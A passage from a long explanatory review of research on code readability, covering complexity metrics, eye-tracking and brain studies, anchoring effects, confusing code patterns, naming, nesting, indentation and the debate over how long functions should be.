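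Whether readers matter more than code depends on which readers and which code an experiment includes. Scalabrino and colleagues deliberately left out trivial and very long methods. If they had included functions of five lines and of 500, the differences between methods would almost certainly have been larger. Experienced people who have worked on one system together for years may differ less than a group that mixes second-year students with professionals. Some of the variation between readers and between methods is also chance, because a person might take two minutes over a method on one day and four on another. Nobody in the experiment read the same method twice, so we can't tell how much of the variation is chance.

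These results do undermine the idea that a score corresponds to a fixed amount of difficulty. A team can use a limit of 15 to help choose which functions to look at first, but not to predict whether a particular reviewer will understand a function that scores 12. For that, they would probably learn more by asking who has worked on that part of the program before.

### Measuring effort in the brain and the eyes

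Physiological measurements don't rely on readers' own judgment of whether they have understood the code, which can be wrong, but the studies have smaller samples. Lavazza and colleagues describe an experiment in which Norman Peitek and colleagues asked 28 people to work out what 12 code snippets did while in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain. Some brain regions become less active when a person concentrates, so the researchers treated a larger drop in activity in these regions as a sign of greater concentration.

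Halstead's measures and DepDegree, a count of the links between the places where a program sets a value and the places where it uses it, tracked concentration fairly well, but lines of code and cyclomatic complexity did not. Muñoz Barón and colleagues add that people concentrated less on the snippets with higher cyclomatic complexity, the opposite of what one would expect. Their pooled figure of 0.00 for Cognitive Complexity comes from the same 12 snippets. With so few snippets, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation below about 0.57, and the experimenters urged caution about the results.

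Other researchers have used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. *NRevisit* cites earlier brain and biometric studies in which complexity metrics often did not match the difficulty that programmers experienced. In its own experiment, 35 programmers read Java programs of up to 50 lines. Before each program, they read a passage from a fairy tale, which served as a baseline for mental effort. The number of times programmers looked back at code predicted the EEG results better than the complexity metrics did.

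That comparison favours eye movements almost by design. A complexity metric gives a program the same score for every reader, so it can't reflect differences between them, and this sample ranged from students without industry experience to professionals with at least three years of it. The count of returning glances comes from the same person at the same moment as the EEG recording. A team can get that count only once somebody has read the code, so it could help them notice that a reviewer is struggling, but it couldn't replace a complexity limit that a programmer checks before asking for a review.

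### Predicting answers with a model of human behaviour

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tried to predict readers' answers without any metric. They used Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. The experiment tested whether what Centaur had learned from tasks such as remembering sequences and choosing between gambles would carry over to reading code.

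The researchers rewrote nine published code-comprehension experiments as text and compared the models' predicted answers with the participants' answers. Centaur's predictions were closer than those of the original Llama 3.1. The researchers then removed parts of the input to see which ones mattered. Centaur benefited more than Llama from information about the task and depended less on the participants' earlier answers. This suggests that it had learned something about how people approach such tasks, beyond copying the pattern of their answers.

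About 90% of the trials used to test Centaur come from four experiments that Muñoz Barón and colleagues had already pooled, so most of the code is short. More than half of all the trials are readability ratings from a single experiment. The researchers compared Centaur with its parent model, which dates from 2024, and not with lines of code or Cognitive Complexity, so the result does not show whether Centaur would give a team better warnings than the tools the team already has. If the approach works on longer code, its main advantage is that a model can take account of names and meaning, which the metrics ignore.

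### How a displayed score changes people's judgment

Programmers usually see these metrics alongside the code, and the number can influence their opinion. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect, in which people who start from a given number tend to stay too close to it. *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 43 master's students of software engineering in Germany.

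Each student worked through the same three Java methods, all with a Cognitive Complexity of 19. The researchers had warned them that there might be bugs, so for five inputs per method they wrote down both the result the documentation specified and the result the code would actually return. Next to the code, the screen showed an invented "understandability" score on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group saw a 4 beside every method and the other saw an 8. To make the score believable, the researchers had first shown it with an easy example marked 1 and a hard one marked 9. Neither the students nor the researchers knew who was in which group until the analysis.

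After each method, the students gave their own rating on the same scale. Over the three methods, the ratings of students who had seen a 4 added up to an average of 15.4 out of 30, compared with 20.8 for those who had seen an 8. That is about 5.1 and 6.9 per method, so a four-point difference in the displayed score produced a difference of nearly two points in the students' ratings. By the usual conventions, this is a large effect.

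Both groups of students averaged 0.37 on a measure that combined speed and correctness, but with 43 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. No group worked without a complexity score, so the result does not show whether the 4 made the code seem easier, the 8 made it seem harder, or both. Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, studied the same question for the wording of the task that an experimenter gives to participants.

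The finding means that if developers can see a metric's score when they rate code, some of their agreement with it may be anchoring, which makes their ratings weaker evidence for the metric. Lenarduzzi and colleagues hid the metrics from their participants for this reason. SonarSource's acceptance test, described in the previous section, could not hide the warnings because it measured how developers responded to them. Some developers may have judged a function too complex because the tool had flagged it.

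In code review, the same effect could make a reviewer who sees a low score feel that a change is simple. It is somewhat reassuring that the students who saw the 4 did no worse, but they had to work out the results for five inputs before they could move on. Reviewers decide for themselves when to stop reading, and the experiment did not test whether a low score makes people stop sooner.

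## How nesting, names and data flow slow a reader down

A correlation between a complexity score and reading time doesn't show which feature of the code slowed readers down. To find out, researchers write versions of the same code that differ in one respect and compare how people do on each.

### Tracing and recognising

To trace `total_fine`, the library function from the first section, for three books that are 2, 5 and 10 days late, a reader follows the order in which its lines run (the control flow) and remembers the current values. The total starts at 0, stays there after the first book, rises to 1.00 after the second and reaches 4.50 after the third. The reader also has to remember which book is next and which condition applies. People can hold only a few such things in mind at once, so each extra value or condition makes them more likely to lose one and have to look back.

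Experienced programmers avoid much of this work by recognising familiar code.

```
total = 0
for i in range(1, 101):
    total = total + i
```

A reader who recognizes that a loop adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 can give the answer, 5,050, without tracing all hundred iterations. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson use the same example in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* to distinguish "interpretation", tracing the code to its output, from "comprehension", understanding its purpose well enough to state it. Grouping several lines into one familiar unit is called chunking. In the early 1980s, Soloway and Ehrlich described these units as programming plans, stock fragments of code for common jobs, and found that experts rely on them.

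A beacon is a cue that leads the reader to expect a particular familiar unit of code, such as the name `total` above a loop. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021), a review of experiments with human readers, cites Wiedenbeck's work on beacons. Gellenbeck and Cook studied variable and procedure names as beacons.

An eye-tracking experiment described by Feitelson shows how much chunking can reduce reading effort. Twenty students each read one of two versions of some image-processing code. One version checked each of a pixel's eight neighbours with nearly identical lines, and the other avoided this repetition by first adding a border to the image. The repetitive version was longer (49 lines against 33) and had a higher cyclomatic complexity (18 against 13), but students found it easier. They spent about 40% less time on each repetition than on the one before. At that rate, eight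 repetitions take about as much attention as two and a half separate blocks, while cyclomatic complexity counts all eight in full.

### Loops, conditions and negation

Ajami and colleagues' experiment with 220 professional developers, which supplied the shifted loops in the first section, mainly compared ways of checking whether a number lies in one of several ranges. In Python, two of the versions would look roughly like this:

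```
if (x > 0 and x < 10) or (x > 20 and x < 30):
    print(1)

ranges = [[0, 10], [20, 30]]
for i in range(2):
    if x > ranges[i][0] and x < ranges[i][1]:
        print(1)
```

The developers were timed as they worked out what the code would print. Where possible, the same developer saw both versions in a comparison, which removes much of the variation between readers that affected the experiments in the previous section. The times below come only from developers who answered both versions correctly.

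| First version | Second version | Average time, seconds | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions only | Loop over the ranges | 17.8 / 40.5 | 21% / 39% |
| Two ranges | Three ranges | 20.6 / 24.0 | 15% / 21% |
| Ranges checked one after another | Ranges repeatedly split in half | 17.4 / 21.4 | 12% / 25% |
| Nested conditions | One long condition | 19.5 / 21.2 | 21% / 14% |
| Condition listing what to include | "Not" around a list of what to exclude | 24.0 / 26.7 | 8% / 36% |
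| Loop counting up | Loop counting down | 16.2 / 20.6 | 23% / 34% |
| Usual loop limits | Shifted loop limits | 15.5 / 15.0 | 23% / 39% |

The researchers made 31 such comparisons, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between loops and conditions is far too large for that. In the loop versions, the reader also had to look up the limits in a list or calculate them from the loop counter, so the comparison doesn't test loops alone. Calculating the limits took longer (47 seconds against 35), but people made more mistakes with the list. Ajami and colleagues suggest that the arithmetic looked hard and made people careful.

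The effect of negation depended on how the condition was written. Putting "not" around a list of exclusions led to many more errors, but checking one wide range and then ruling out the gaps was not reliably harder than the plain condition. *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* (2024) also reports that the time 205 professional developers needed for logical expressions of similar size varied significantly. Cyclomatic complexity depends on the number of conditions, so adding a "not" does not change it.

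### Small patterns that mislead

Code only a few symbols long can confuse people. Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, call the smallest confusing patterns "atoms of confusion". They collected candidate patterns from code known to be confusing, then tested 73 participants on these patterns and on plainer code that did the same thing. Participants misread the confusing versions substantially more often. Popular software uses such patterns, and some style guides recommend them.

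In C, if `count` is 5, the line `copy = count++;` stores 5 in `copy` and then raises `count` to 6. A reader who misses the order will think both are 6. The change to `count` is a side effect, something a line does besides producing its main result. Lavazza and colleagues describe an experiment by Dolado and colleagues, who asked 51 professionals and students the same questions about pairs of C fragments, one with such increments and one without. Participants performed significantly worse on the fragments with side effects.

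In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the test of atoms with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake than with the plain version. A ratio as high as 56 is possible only when hardly anyone gets the plain version wrong, and the students were novices. The finding still matters for review because a reviewer who misreads what the code does has no reason to look again.

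### Names

The metrics in earlier sections ignore names, but readers depend on them. Lavazza and colleagues report that Hofmeister and colleagues timed 72 professional C# developers finding defects in short pieces of code. The developers found defects 19% faster when names were full words, such as `first`, than when they were abbreviations, such as `frs`, or single letters. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters, so abbreviating a word seems to remove most of its benefit to the reader.

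Names can mislead as well as help. In another experiment that Feitelson describes, nine professional developers read six functions from popular Java projects, either with the original variable names or with the letters a, b, c and so on. For a function called `indexOfAny`, the developers who had the names took 2 to 7 minutes to work out its purpose. The others took 12 to 22 minutes, even though the researchers revealed some of the names after ten minutes. Developers with the names were also faster on two other functions, but by less.

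For the other three functions, the names made no difference to the time. Developers misunderstood two of these functions in four cases, and each time the developer had seen the original names. One function had an input called `length`, but the name didn't make clear that it meant the desired length of the result. With only nine people, the four mistakes could be a coincidence. But they fit the account of beacons, since a reader who trusts the wrong cue will recognise the wrong pattern, while a reader who sees only letters has to trace the code.

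### Nesting and early exits

Cognitive Complexity gives extra points for nesting, on the theory that a reader inside several conditions has to remember all of them. The evidence for this is mixed. In Ajami and colleagues' experiment, the nested conditions were much longer and deeper than the single long condition, but people read them slightly faster. Participants who were observed during the experiment also said the nested version was much easier, perhaps because they could follow one path a step at a time.

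However, when the ranges came one after another, 18% of answers were wrong for the nested version and 8% for the single condition. The researchers reported no significant difference, but they tested only whether the single condition led to more errors, so their test could not detect that it led to fewer. The nested version may therefore have felt easier without helping people make fewer mistakes.

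A larger experiment supports less nesting. Lubo Argumedo (2019), in *Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión*, tested 275 people, most of them students, on short Java methods for four simple jobs, such as turning a mark into a letter grade. Each job had a nested and a flatter solution, each in a correct and a faulty version. Participants read one solution for each job, answered a multiple-choice question about it, rated their confidence and judged whether the method was correct.

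People read the flatter methods faster and answered the question correctly more often. They were also 0.45 standard deviations more confident and rated the flatter code 1.10 standard deviations more readable, a very large effect. When they saw both versions side by side, about 87% found the flatter one more readable. However, the flatter methods were also about six lines shorter on average, which Lubo Argumedo gives as a probable reason people read them faster.

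It is less clear whether flatter code helps people find bugs, which matters most for review. The thesis's abstract suggests that it does, but its discussion reports no such benefit when people judged whether a method was correct. People tended to accept faulty methods as correct, however the code was written.

The two experiments are compatible because they replaced nesting with different things. Ajami and colleagues moved the same logic into one dense condition, and readers took slightly longer over it. A programmer who does this to satisfy a nesting rule may not make the code any easier to read.

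Another way to remove nesting is to handle the exceptional cases first and leave the function early. Programmers call these early exits guard clauses. Here are two versions of a rule for lending books.

```
def can_borrow_nested(member, book):
    if member.active:
        if member.fines == 0:
            if book.on_shelf:
                return True
    return False

def can_borrow_early(member, book):
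    if not member.active:
        return False
    if member.fines > 0:
        return False
    if not book.on_shelf:
        return False
    return True
```

Cyclomatic complexity is 4 for both versions, while Cognitive Complexity falls from 6 to 3. In the second version, a reader can finish with each condition before going on to the next. However, it is two lines longer and adds some negation, which can itself cause errors.

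In O'Reilly's *Guard Clauses*, the programmer Kent Beck recommends guard clauses, or early exits, when the rest of a routine sits inside a single condition, but warns that a routine with seven or eight of them is not easier to read. His advice comes from experience. Lubo Argumedo's thesis tested reduced nesting in general, so it is only indirect evidence for early exits.

### Indentation

Indentation lets a reader see nesting without counting brackets. *Indentation in Source Code*, by Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, found little evidence in earlier research that it helps, though most programmers would expect it to. The paper lists 12 experiments in nine publications, most of which detected no effect. Miara and colleagues did find an effect in 1983, when they gave 86 participants a 13-question quiz on a Pascal program. Bauer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2019 with a Java version,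 an eye tracker and 39 participants, and found no effect.

Morzeck and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which ten students and ten professional developers had to work out what short Java programs would print. The programs consisted only of `if` statements and print commands. Without indentation, correct answers took 179% longer on average. Students and professionals did not differ noticeably.

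In one of their examples, a program compares two inputs and, if they differ, checks several more conditions. When both inputs are 5, a reader of the indented version can skip nine lines to the matching `else`. Without indentation, the reader has to go through those lines and match up the brackets to find the `else`.

The disagreement with earlier work probably comes from the tasks. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* points out that an experiment can detect a benefit from indentation only if the task depends on the block structure. Many older studies asked people to memorise textbook programs, repair them or answer general questions about them. Morzeck and colleagues wrote code in which the block structure was nearly all there was to understand, so 179% is probably near the top of the range for ordinary code.

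The study closest to code review is by Albayrak and Davenport, who in 2010 gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java containing six functional defects. Students whose copies were badly indented found 25% fewer defects. Morzeck and colleagues note that the publication contains few details of the code or the defects. Still, a formatting tool can fix indentation with almost no effort, so doing it would be worthwhile even if the benefit were much smaller.

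### Data flow

Branches and nesting determine whether a line runs, but a reader also has to know the values that the line uses. DepDegree, the count from the previous section of links between setting and using a value, partly measures this. These two functions have the same length and no branches.

```
def chain(a):
    b = a + 2
    c = b * 3
    d = c - 4
    e = d * 5
    return e

def web(a):
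    b = a + 2
    c = b * a
    d = c - a
    e = d * b
    return e
```

For an input of 5, the steps in `chain` are 7, 21, 17 and 85. Each line needs only the result of the line before, so the reader can forget everything else. In `web`, the steps are 7, 35, 30 and 210, and the reader has to remember the original 5 until the third step and the 7 until the fourth.

If the function's input counts as an earlier value, each of the five lines in `chain` depends on one earlier value, so its DepDegree is 5. In `web`, the three middle lines each depend on two, which raises the total to 8. Both functions have six SLOC, a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a Cognitive Complexity of 0. Halstead volume even ranks them in the wrong order (83.8 for `chain` and 76.1 for `web`), because `web` reuses its variables where `chain` introduces new numbers.

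Branches and loops can add links. In `total_fine`, the last line returns a total that may come from the line that set it to 0 or from the line inside the loop, so that one use counts as two links.

DepDegree ignores distance, however. A value set one line earlier counts the same as one set forty lines earlier, although the second is harder to remember.

### Whether one metric could cover all of this

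Feitelson uses results like these to argue that researchers should stop building metrics from intuition. One proposal he criticises gives an `if` a weight of 2, a loop 3 and parallel code 4, with no measurements to support them. He would set the weights by experiment instead. On Ajami and colleagues' data, a loop should count for about twice as much as an `if`, and each repetition of a block should count for 40% less than the one before. He presents both figures as first estimates.

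Feitelson also doubts that this process would ever produce one complete metric. Repetition shows that the difficulty of a block depends on what the reader has already seen, so adding up the difficulty of the parts gives the wrong total. Names raise a deeper problem, because a word that is clear to the programmer who wrote it may mislead a reader, and no calculation on the code alone can detect this. He concludes that the code may not even be the main factor in how hard it is to understand, and that researchers should use experiments to learn where metrics fail.

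Flatter code can help some readers much more than others. In Lubo Argumedo's thesis experiment, which was in English, most participants were native Spanish speakers. Flatter code raised readability ratings by 1.33 standard deviations among participants who rated their English reading as very good. Among the small group who rated theirs as very poor, the increase was 0.12 and could easily have been chance.

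In Ajami and colleagues' data, by contrast, reading time varied more between snippets than between readers. In their model, a snippet one standard deviation harder than average took about 31% longer to read, while a person one standard deviation slower than average took about 15% longer. Their snippets were designed to differ and required no subject knowledge. Scalabrino and colleagues used methods from real systems, and found that readers varied at least as much as the code. The reader probably matters more as the code demands more outside knowledge. This supports Feitelson's doubts about a complete metric, but it also suggests that measured weights could improve on the present ones for plain logic.

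### Using a crude metric to find outliers

An incomplete metric can still be useful. A team with 5,000 functions may only want to know which twenty to look at first, and a rough ranking of the most extreme scores is enough for that. Differences between readers could easily outweigh the difference between scores of 12 and 16, but they are much less likely to outweigh the difference between 5 and 80.

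Lavazza and colleagues set a stricter condition, arguing that a team should act on a threshold only if there is solid evidence that the measure is related to understandability. Otherwise the team may waste effort on needless changes and even make its software worse. In the case of the image-processing functions, a cyclomatic complexity limit of 15, such as NASA's, would flag the repetitive version, which scored 18, and pass the other, which scored 13 and was harder to understand. A programmer who rewrote the first version to meet the limit could end up with the second.

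This is a good reason to let a person decide what to do about a flagged function, as McCabe did when he exempted long lists of separate cases. Checking a function that turns out to be fine takes a few minutes, while a compulsory rewrite takes longer and can introduce defects.

Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, found that the number of lines in a method correlates heavily with earlier comprehension metrics, and they warn that length may have distorted earlier results. Sorting functions by length, the simplest metric, would probably find many of the same outliers, so it may be enough for a team that only wants to find extremes.

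## How long a function should be

A team that wants to limit function length must decide how long is too long, and two well-known authors give nearly opposite advice. Robert C. Martin, an American programmer and consultant, wants functions to be very short, while John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford University, thinks that many short functions make a program harder to understand. They debated the question between September 2024 and February 2025, and the second edition of *Clean Code* (Martin, 2025) includes the exchange as an appendix.

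### Short functions and deep ones

Pearson's sample chapter of *Clean Code* says that most functions should be "just a handful of lines". Whenever a few lines do something that a programmer could reasonably name, Martin wants them in a function with that name. His example is a 15-SLOC Java method that finds, say, the last Friday before a given date. He splits it into three methods of four or five lines each. The top one checks the weekday and subtracts the right number of days, and two helpers supply the details. Martin argues that most readers will look at the top method, agree with it and move on without opening the others.

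Part of the improvement in this example comes from Martin replacing an `if` and `else` containing two awkward formulas with one shorter expression, which would have made the original method easier to read even without splitting it.

He also expects short functions to limit the damage from later changes. In a longer example, a program that bills customers for conference rooms, he puts the tax calculation in its own method so that a programmer who changes the tax rules is unlikely to break the discounts. He calls his principles guidelines that programmers may set aside. Other writers are stricter. In *How Developers Extract Functions*, Braver and Feitelson (2022) mention a book by Clausen that is named after its rule that functions should have no more than five lines.

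Ousterhout starts from the idea that people's ability to understand a system limits what they can build. In SE Radio's *Episode 520 John Ousterhout on A Philosophy of Software Design* (2022), he says the ideal module solves a hard problem internally and gives the rest of the program a simple way to use it, so only the few people who work on the module have to deal with its complexity. He calls such modules deep. *'A Philosophy of Software Design' by John Ousterhout* (2025), a review of his book, explains that short methods are "shallow" by this standard, because each one adds an interface (what a caller has to know to use it) and hides little complexity in return. The reviewer partly disagrees, because each short method can have a clear name.

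Here are two ways to calculate the library fine for one book, with three free days and a cap of 10.

```
def fine(days):
    return capped(raw_fine(days))

def raw_fine(days):
    return 0.50 * chargeable_days(days)

def chargeable_days(days):
    return max(days - 3, 0)

def capped(amount):
    return min(amount, 10)
```

```
def fine(days):
    chargeable_days = max(days - 3, 0)
    return min(0.50 * chargeable_days, 10)
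```

Both versions charge 1.00 for a book that is 5 days late and 10.00 for one that is 30 days late. In the first, a programmer who needs to change the cap can find it under its own name, but a reader checking the whole calculation has to follow three calls. The second puts the calculation in one place and keeps the most useful name as a variable. Both satisfy the five-line rule, so a length limit doesn't help in choosing between them.

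Neither Martin nor Ousterhout has measurements to support his position. Braver and Feitelson quote the first edition of Martin's book, in which he wrote of very short functions, "This is not an assertion that I can justify." He relied on nearly four decades of experience writing functions of all lengths, including several of 3,000 lines. Ousterhout told SE Radio that he believes the benefits of good design far outweigh the effort, but that nobody has been able to measure them.

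Braver and Feitelson knew of only one study that gave a specific best size, and it was about thirty years old. In it, Banker and colleagues analysed the maintenance of large COBOL projects and put the optimum at 44 statements per procedure, COBOL's counterpart to a function. An optimum implies that procedures can also be too short, which fits Ousterhout's view better than Martin's. But a COBOL statement is a different unit from a line of Java, so a team can't simply adopt the number. Fenton and Neil argue against the idea of an ideal size, which they call the "Goldilocks conjecture".

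### Where the limit of 24 lines comes from

The 24-line limit that Chowdhury and colleagues recommend for Java is based on much more data. They tracked each method in 49 projects for two years. They used the same window for every method because older methods have had more time to change, whatever their length. They chose two years because a longer window would have excluded more methods and a shorter one would have missed more changes.

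They also matched each change to the method's length just before the change. Suppose a method starts at 20 lines, grows to 50, stays at 50 through two more edits and then shrinks to 22. They would count one revision for the 20-line version, three for the 50-line version and none for the last. Without this step, a study could count edits made to a long method as edits to a short one.

In all 49 projects, longer methods changed more often and had more bug fixes, but the strength of the relationship varied widely. Kendall's correlation between length and number of revisions was 0.05 in docx4j and 0.56 in voldemort. For bug fixes, it was 0.05 in cucumber-jvm and 0.29 in xerces2-j.

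A positive correlation shows only that shorter is better. To set a limit, Chowdhury and colleagues used a procedure by Alves and colleagues based on the lengths of existing methods. Suppose one project has methods of 10, 20 and 10 lines, and another has methods of 20, 10 and 20 lines. Methods of 10 lines contain half of the code in the first project and a fifth in the second. Averaging these shares gives 35% and counts each project equally, regardless of its size. The procedure then increases the length until methods of that length or shorter contain, on average, at least 70% of the code, which happens here at 20 lines.

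For the 49 real projects, the first cutoff was 24 lines. Methods of up to 36 lines covered 80% of the code, and methods of up to 63 lines covered 90%. The study used these three cutoffs to class methods as small, medium, large or very large.

This calculation doesn't use data on changes or bugs. If every method in the 49 projects had been twice as long, the same procedure would have produced a limit of 48. The 70% is also a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that other cut-offs might be more useful. They defend 24 as a compromise, since programmers would find a lower limit harder to keep to and a higher one would allow methods that need more maintenance. But 24 describes how these programmers already write most of their code, and no one identified it as the length beyond which methods start to cause trouble.

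### How much more often longer methods change

Chowdhury and colleagues then used Cliff's delta to test whether the four groups differed in practice. If you pick one method at random from each of two groups, Cliff's delta is the chance that the longer one had more revisions, minus the chance that it had fewer. By the convention they used, a value below 0.147 is negligible, one up to 0.33 is small, one up to 0.474 is medium, and anything higher is large.

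The table shows the percentage of projects in which each difference fell into each class. "Text changed" is the number of characters that programmers added, deleted or altered.

| Lengths compared (SLOC) | Measure | Negligible | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 / 25–36 | Revisions | 0 | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| | Text changed | 0 | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| | Bug fixes | 39 | 57 | 4 | 0 |
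| 25–36 / 37–63 | Revisions | 35 | 58 | 2 | 4 |
| | Text changed | 19 | 60 | 17 | 4 |
| | Bug fixes | 71 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| 37–63 / 64 or more | Revisions | 30 | 59 | 7 | 5 |
| | Text changed | 23 | 45 | 25 | 7 |
| | Bug fixes | 52 | 43 | 2 | 2 |

The biggest differences are between small and medium methods, and the researchers conclude that letting a small method become medium does more harm than letting a medium one become large. But the way the methods are grouped could also explain this pattern. The small group ranges from tiny methods to 24-line ones, so a 30-line method is probably several times as long as a typical small one. The medium and large groups are proportionally much closer in length. Testing whether something changes at 24 lines would mean comparing methods of, say, 20 to 24 lines with methods of 25 to 29, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

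For bug fixes, the differences were mostly negligible or small at every boundary. Errors in the data may have hidden part of a real difference, since the researchers estimated that finding bug fixes by keyword was only about 80% accurate. Still, the evidence that long methods are edited more is much stronger than the evidence that they have more bugs.

The researchers also found that methods of up to 24 lines did much better on cyclomatic complexity, a readability score and the Maintainability Index. Two of these results are nearly automatic, because a short method has little room for branches and the Maintainability Index formula subtracts points for length.

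Even the edit figures need careful reading, because a longer method has more lines that might need changing. If a 30-line method gets three revisions and a 10-line method gets one, both get one revision for every ten lines. Splitting the longer method into three would then leave the total work unchanged.

Edits are also very unevenly spread. *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous* (Chowdhury, 2024) analysed 774,051 methods from 49 Java projects and found that a subset of highly change-prone methods accounted for most of the bugs identified. Machine-learning models could identify these methods effectively as soon as programmers wrote them. This favours focusing on a minority of methods over setting a uniform limit. By default, the Java code checker Checkstyle flags only methods longer than 150 lines. Chowdhury and colleagues want to lower that threshold to 24, but a team that only wants to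 find its extreme cases might reasonably keep it at 150.

In *one pile*, the programmer Kent Beck comments on the debate between Martin and Ousterhout. He calls himself a splitter and Ousterhout a lumper, and says that people should discuss the distribution of function lengths in a program instead of the length of a function. A program can have a few long functions and still consist mostly of short ones.

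### Comparing split code with unsplit code

A direct test of splitting would need two versions of each project, one with long methods and one in which programmers had divided them. No such pairs exist, so Chowdhury and colleagues looked for groups of short methods that could have been one long method. They treated method B as part of method A if only A called it and both had 24 lines or fewer, so they could join several helpers to one caller. They added up each group's lengths, revisions and bug fixes and compared the totals with those of single methods of the same length.

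For example, a 22-line method and an 18-line helper that only it calls would count as a 40-line group. The researchers would compare the group's combined revisions with those of undivided 40-line methods. This answers the objection about lines, since both sides contain the same amount of code.

The study was left with 23 projects after dropping those where its software could not work out which methods called which and those with too few matching methods. Five measures of maintenance for each project gave 115 comparisons, and the split code did better in 84 of them (73%). The difference was negligible in 85 of the 115. The other 30 differences were all small, and about 26 of them favoured the split code. In the five projects with the most data, every difference was negligible. For bug fixes, the difference was small in only two projects and negligible in the rest.

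The 115 comparisons also overlap heavily. Four of the five measures count changes in slightly different ways, so a project in which split code changes less usually counts as four successes.

Several features of the test could have affected the result. If a programmer edits A and its helper together, the split code gets two revisions where a single method would get one, which biases the revision count against splitting. The choice of code probably favours splitting, because problems that divide neatly into short methods may be easier to begin with, and programmers who divide their code may be more careful in other ways. The test also excluded helpers with several callers, although reuse is one of the main reasons for creating a function.

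According to the paper's abstract, splitting larger methods decreases maintenance. The results better fit a weaker claim, also made in the paper, that splitting will not increase it. This is still useful to know, because splitting creates more connections between methods, and a team might have feared that these would add more maintenance than the shorter methods saved.

### Jumping between a call and its body

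Repository data can't show how splitting a function affects its readers. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a camera tracked the eyes of 32 Brazilian undergraduates, with an average of a year's experience in Java, as they worked out what eight short programs would print. Each program had one version with all the code in the main method and another with the central calculation extracted into its own method with a descriptive name. Each student saw four of the programs in the first version and the other four in the second.

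The table gives the median time students spent looking at the relevant lines. For the extracted version, those lines included both the call and the body of the new method.

| What the program does | In one method, seconds | Extracted, seconds | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the next prime number | 121.2 | 53.9 | −56% | No |
| Finds the highest grade | 77.7 | 23.7 | −70% | Yes |
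| Calculates a factorial | 62.2 | 13.1 | −79% | Yes |
| Counts the digits in a number | 34.5 | 26.0 | −25% | No |
| Counts multiples of three | 24.6 | 37.5 | +52% | No |
| Adds the numbers from 1 to n | 8.8 | 21.6 | +146% | Yes |
| Counts even numbers | 4.7 | 9.8 | +108% | Yes |
| Calculates the area of a square | 2.5 | 6.9 | +167% | Yes |

Extracting methods reduced reading time on the four programs that took longest to read as a single method and increased it on the other four. Over all eight programs, reading time fell by 13%, which could easily be chance.

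The extra effort comes from moving back and forth. In the program for the square, the original version multiplies the side by itself in place. With the calculation extracted, a reader meets a call, looks for the method, works out that `lado` (side) now stands for 10, does the multiplication and returns to see what happens to the result. The method's name describes the calculation, but students often checked the body anyway, sometimes more than once. After extraction, the median number of backward eye movements in the relevant code rose from 6 to 12.5 for the program that adds numbers, but fell from 52 to 8 for the factorial.

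The losses are much smaller than the gains in seconds, though the percentages make them look equally important. Extracting the area of a square added about 4 seconds, while extracting the factorial saved 49. However, a program made up of hundreds of one-line methods would repeat that small delay many times, which is close to what Ousterhout objects to.

The method names probably account for much of the large savings. One program looked for the highest grade in the list 7, 8, 9. A student who knows from the name that the method returns the highest grade can answer 9 without following the loop. The single-method version didn't state its purpose, so students had to work it out. A comment above the loop might have helped as much as a new method, but the experiment didn't test that.

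Every name in the experiment was also accurate, so readers could safely trust it. A code reviewer has to consider that a method called "highest grade" might return the lowest. A reader who moves on after the name, as Martin recommends, would miss that defect, while a student tracing the loop might find it. The experiment therefore shows that extraction can help people use correct code, but not whether it helps them check code.

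Other features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about length. The programs had only 6 to 18 lines, far below most limits on function length. The call and the body were always on the same screen. In a large system they may be in different files, which makes each jump harder, although editors can take a programmer straight to the body. The students saw pictures of code, so they couldn't jump this way. Novices also tend to make poor use of beacons such as method names, so experienced programmers might check fewer bodies.

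Da Costa and colleagues also surveyed 58 other novices, who saw both versions side by side. Those who preferred the extracted version of the program that adds numbers mostly said it was easier to read, although students in the experiment had taken more than twice as long on it as on the other version.

### Where developers cut

Few experiments have studied how working developers extract functions. Braver and Feitelson ran one on how people choose what to extract. They merged the functions in a file from Requests, a popular Python library for communicating with web servers, into a single function of 208 lines of code. They asked people to improve it by extracting functions, with no time limit. Most of the 23 who returned their code worked in industry, though more than half of all those who responded had no more than two years of industry experience.

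The participants agreed that the function needed dividing but not on how far to divide it. Each created between 3 and 10 functions and moved between 37% and 95% of the code into them. In the library's own version, 51% of this code is in separate functions. Most participants extracted more, perhaps because the instructions told them to extract. They disagreed most about a long passage with three nested `try` blocks, which sends a request and handles the many ways it can fail. Some moved the whole passage into one function, and others moved only parts of it.

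The functions they created were short. About 55% had 10 to 14 lines, and 80% had between 5 and 30. Yet when asked what mattered in extracting functions, the participants rated length lowest. On a scale from 1 to 5, being close to an ideal length scored 2.65 and being as short as possible scored 2.72, while keeping each function's logic cohesive scored 4.62. When asked for an ideal length, most either said there wasn't one or chose 20 to 30 lines, which is longer than most of the functions they had just written. Programmers may therefore write short functions by giving each one a single job, without a set limit. Martin's advice may also have influenced them, since 61% knew of the "clean code" approach and nearly all of those agreed with it.

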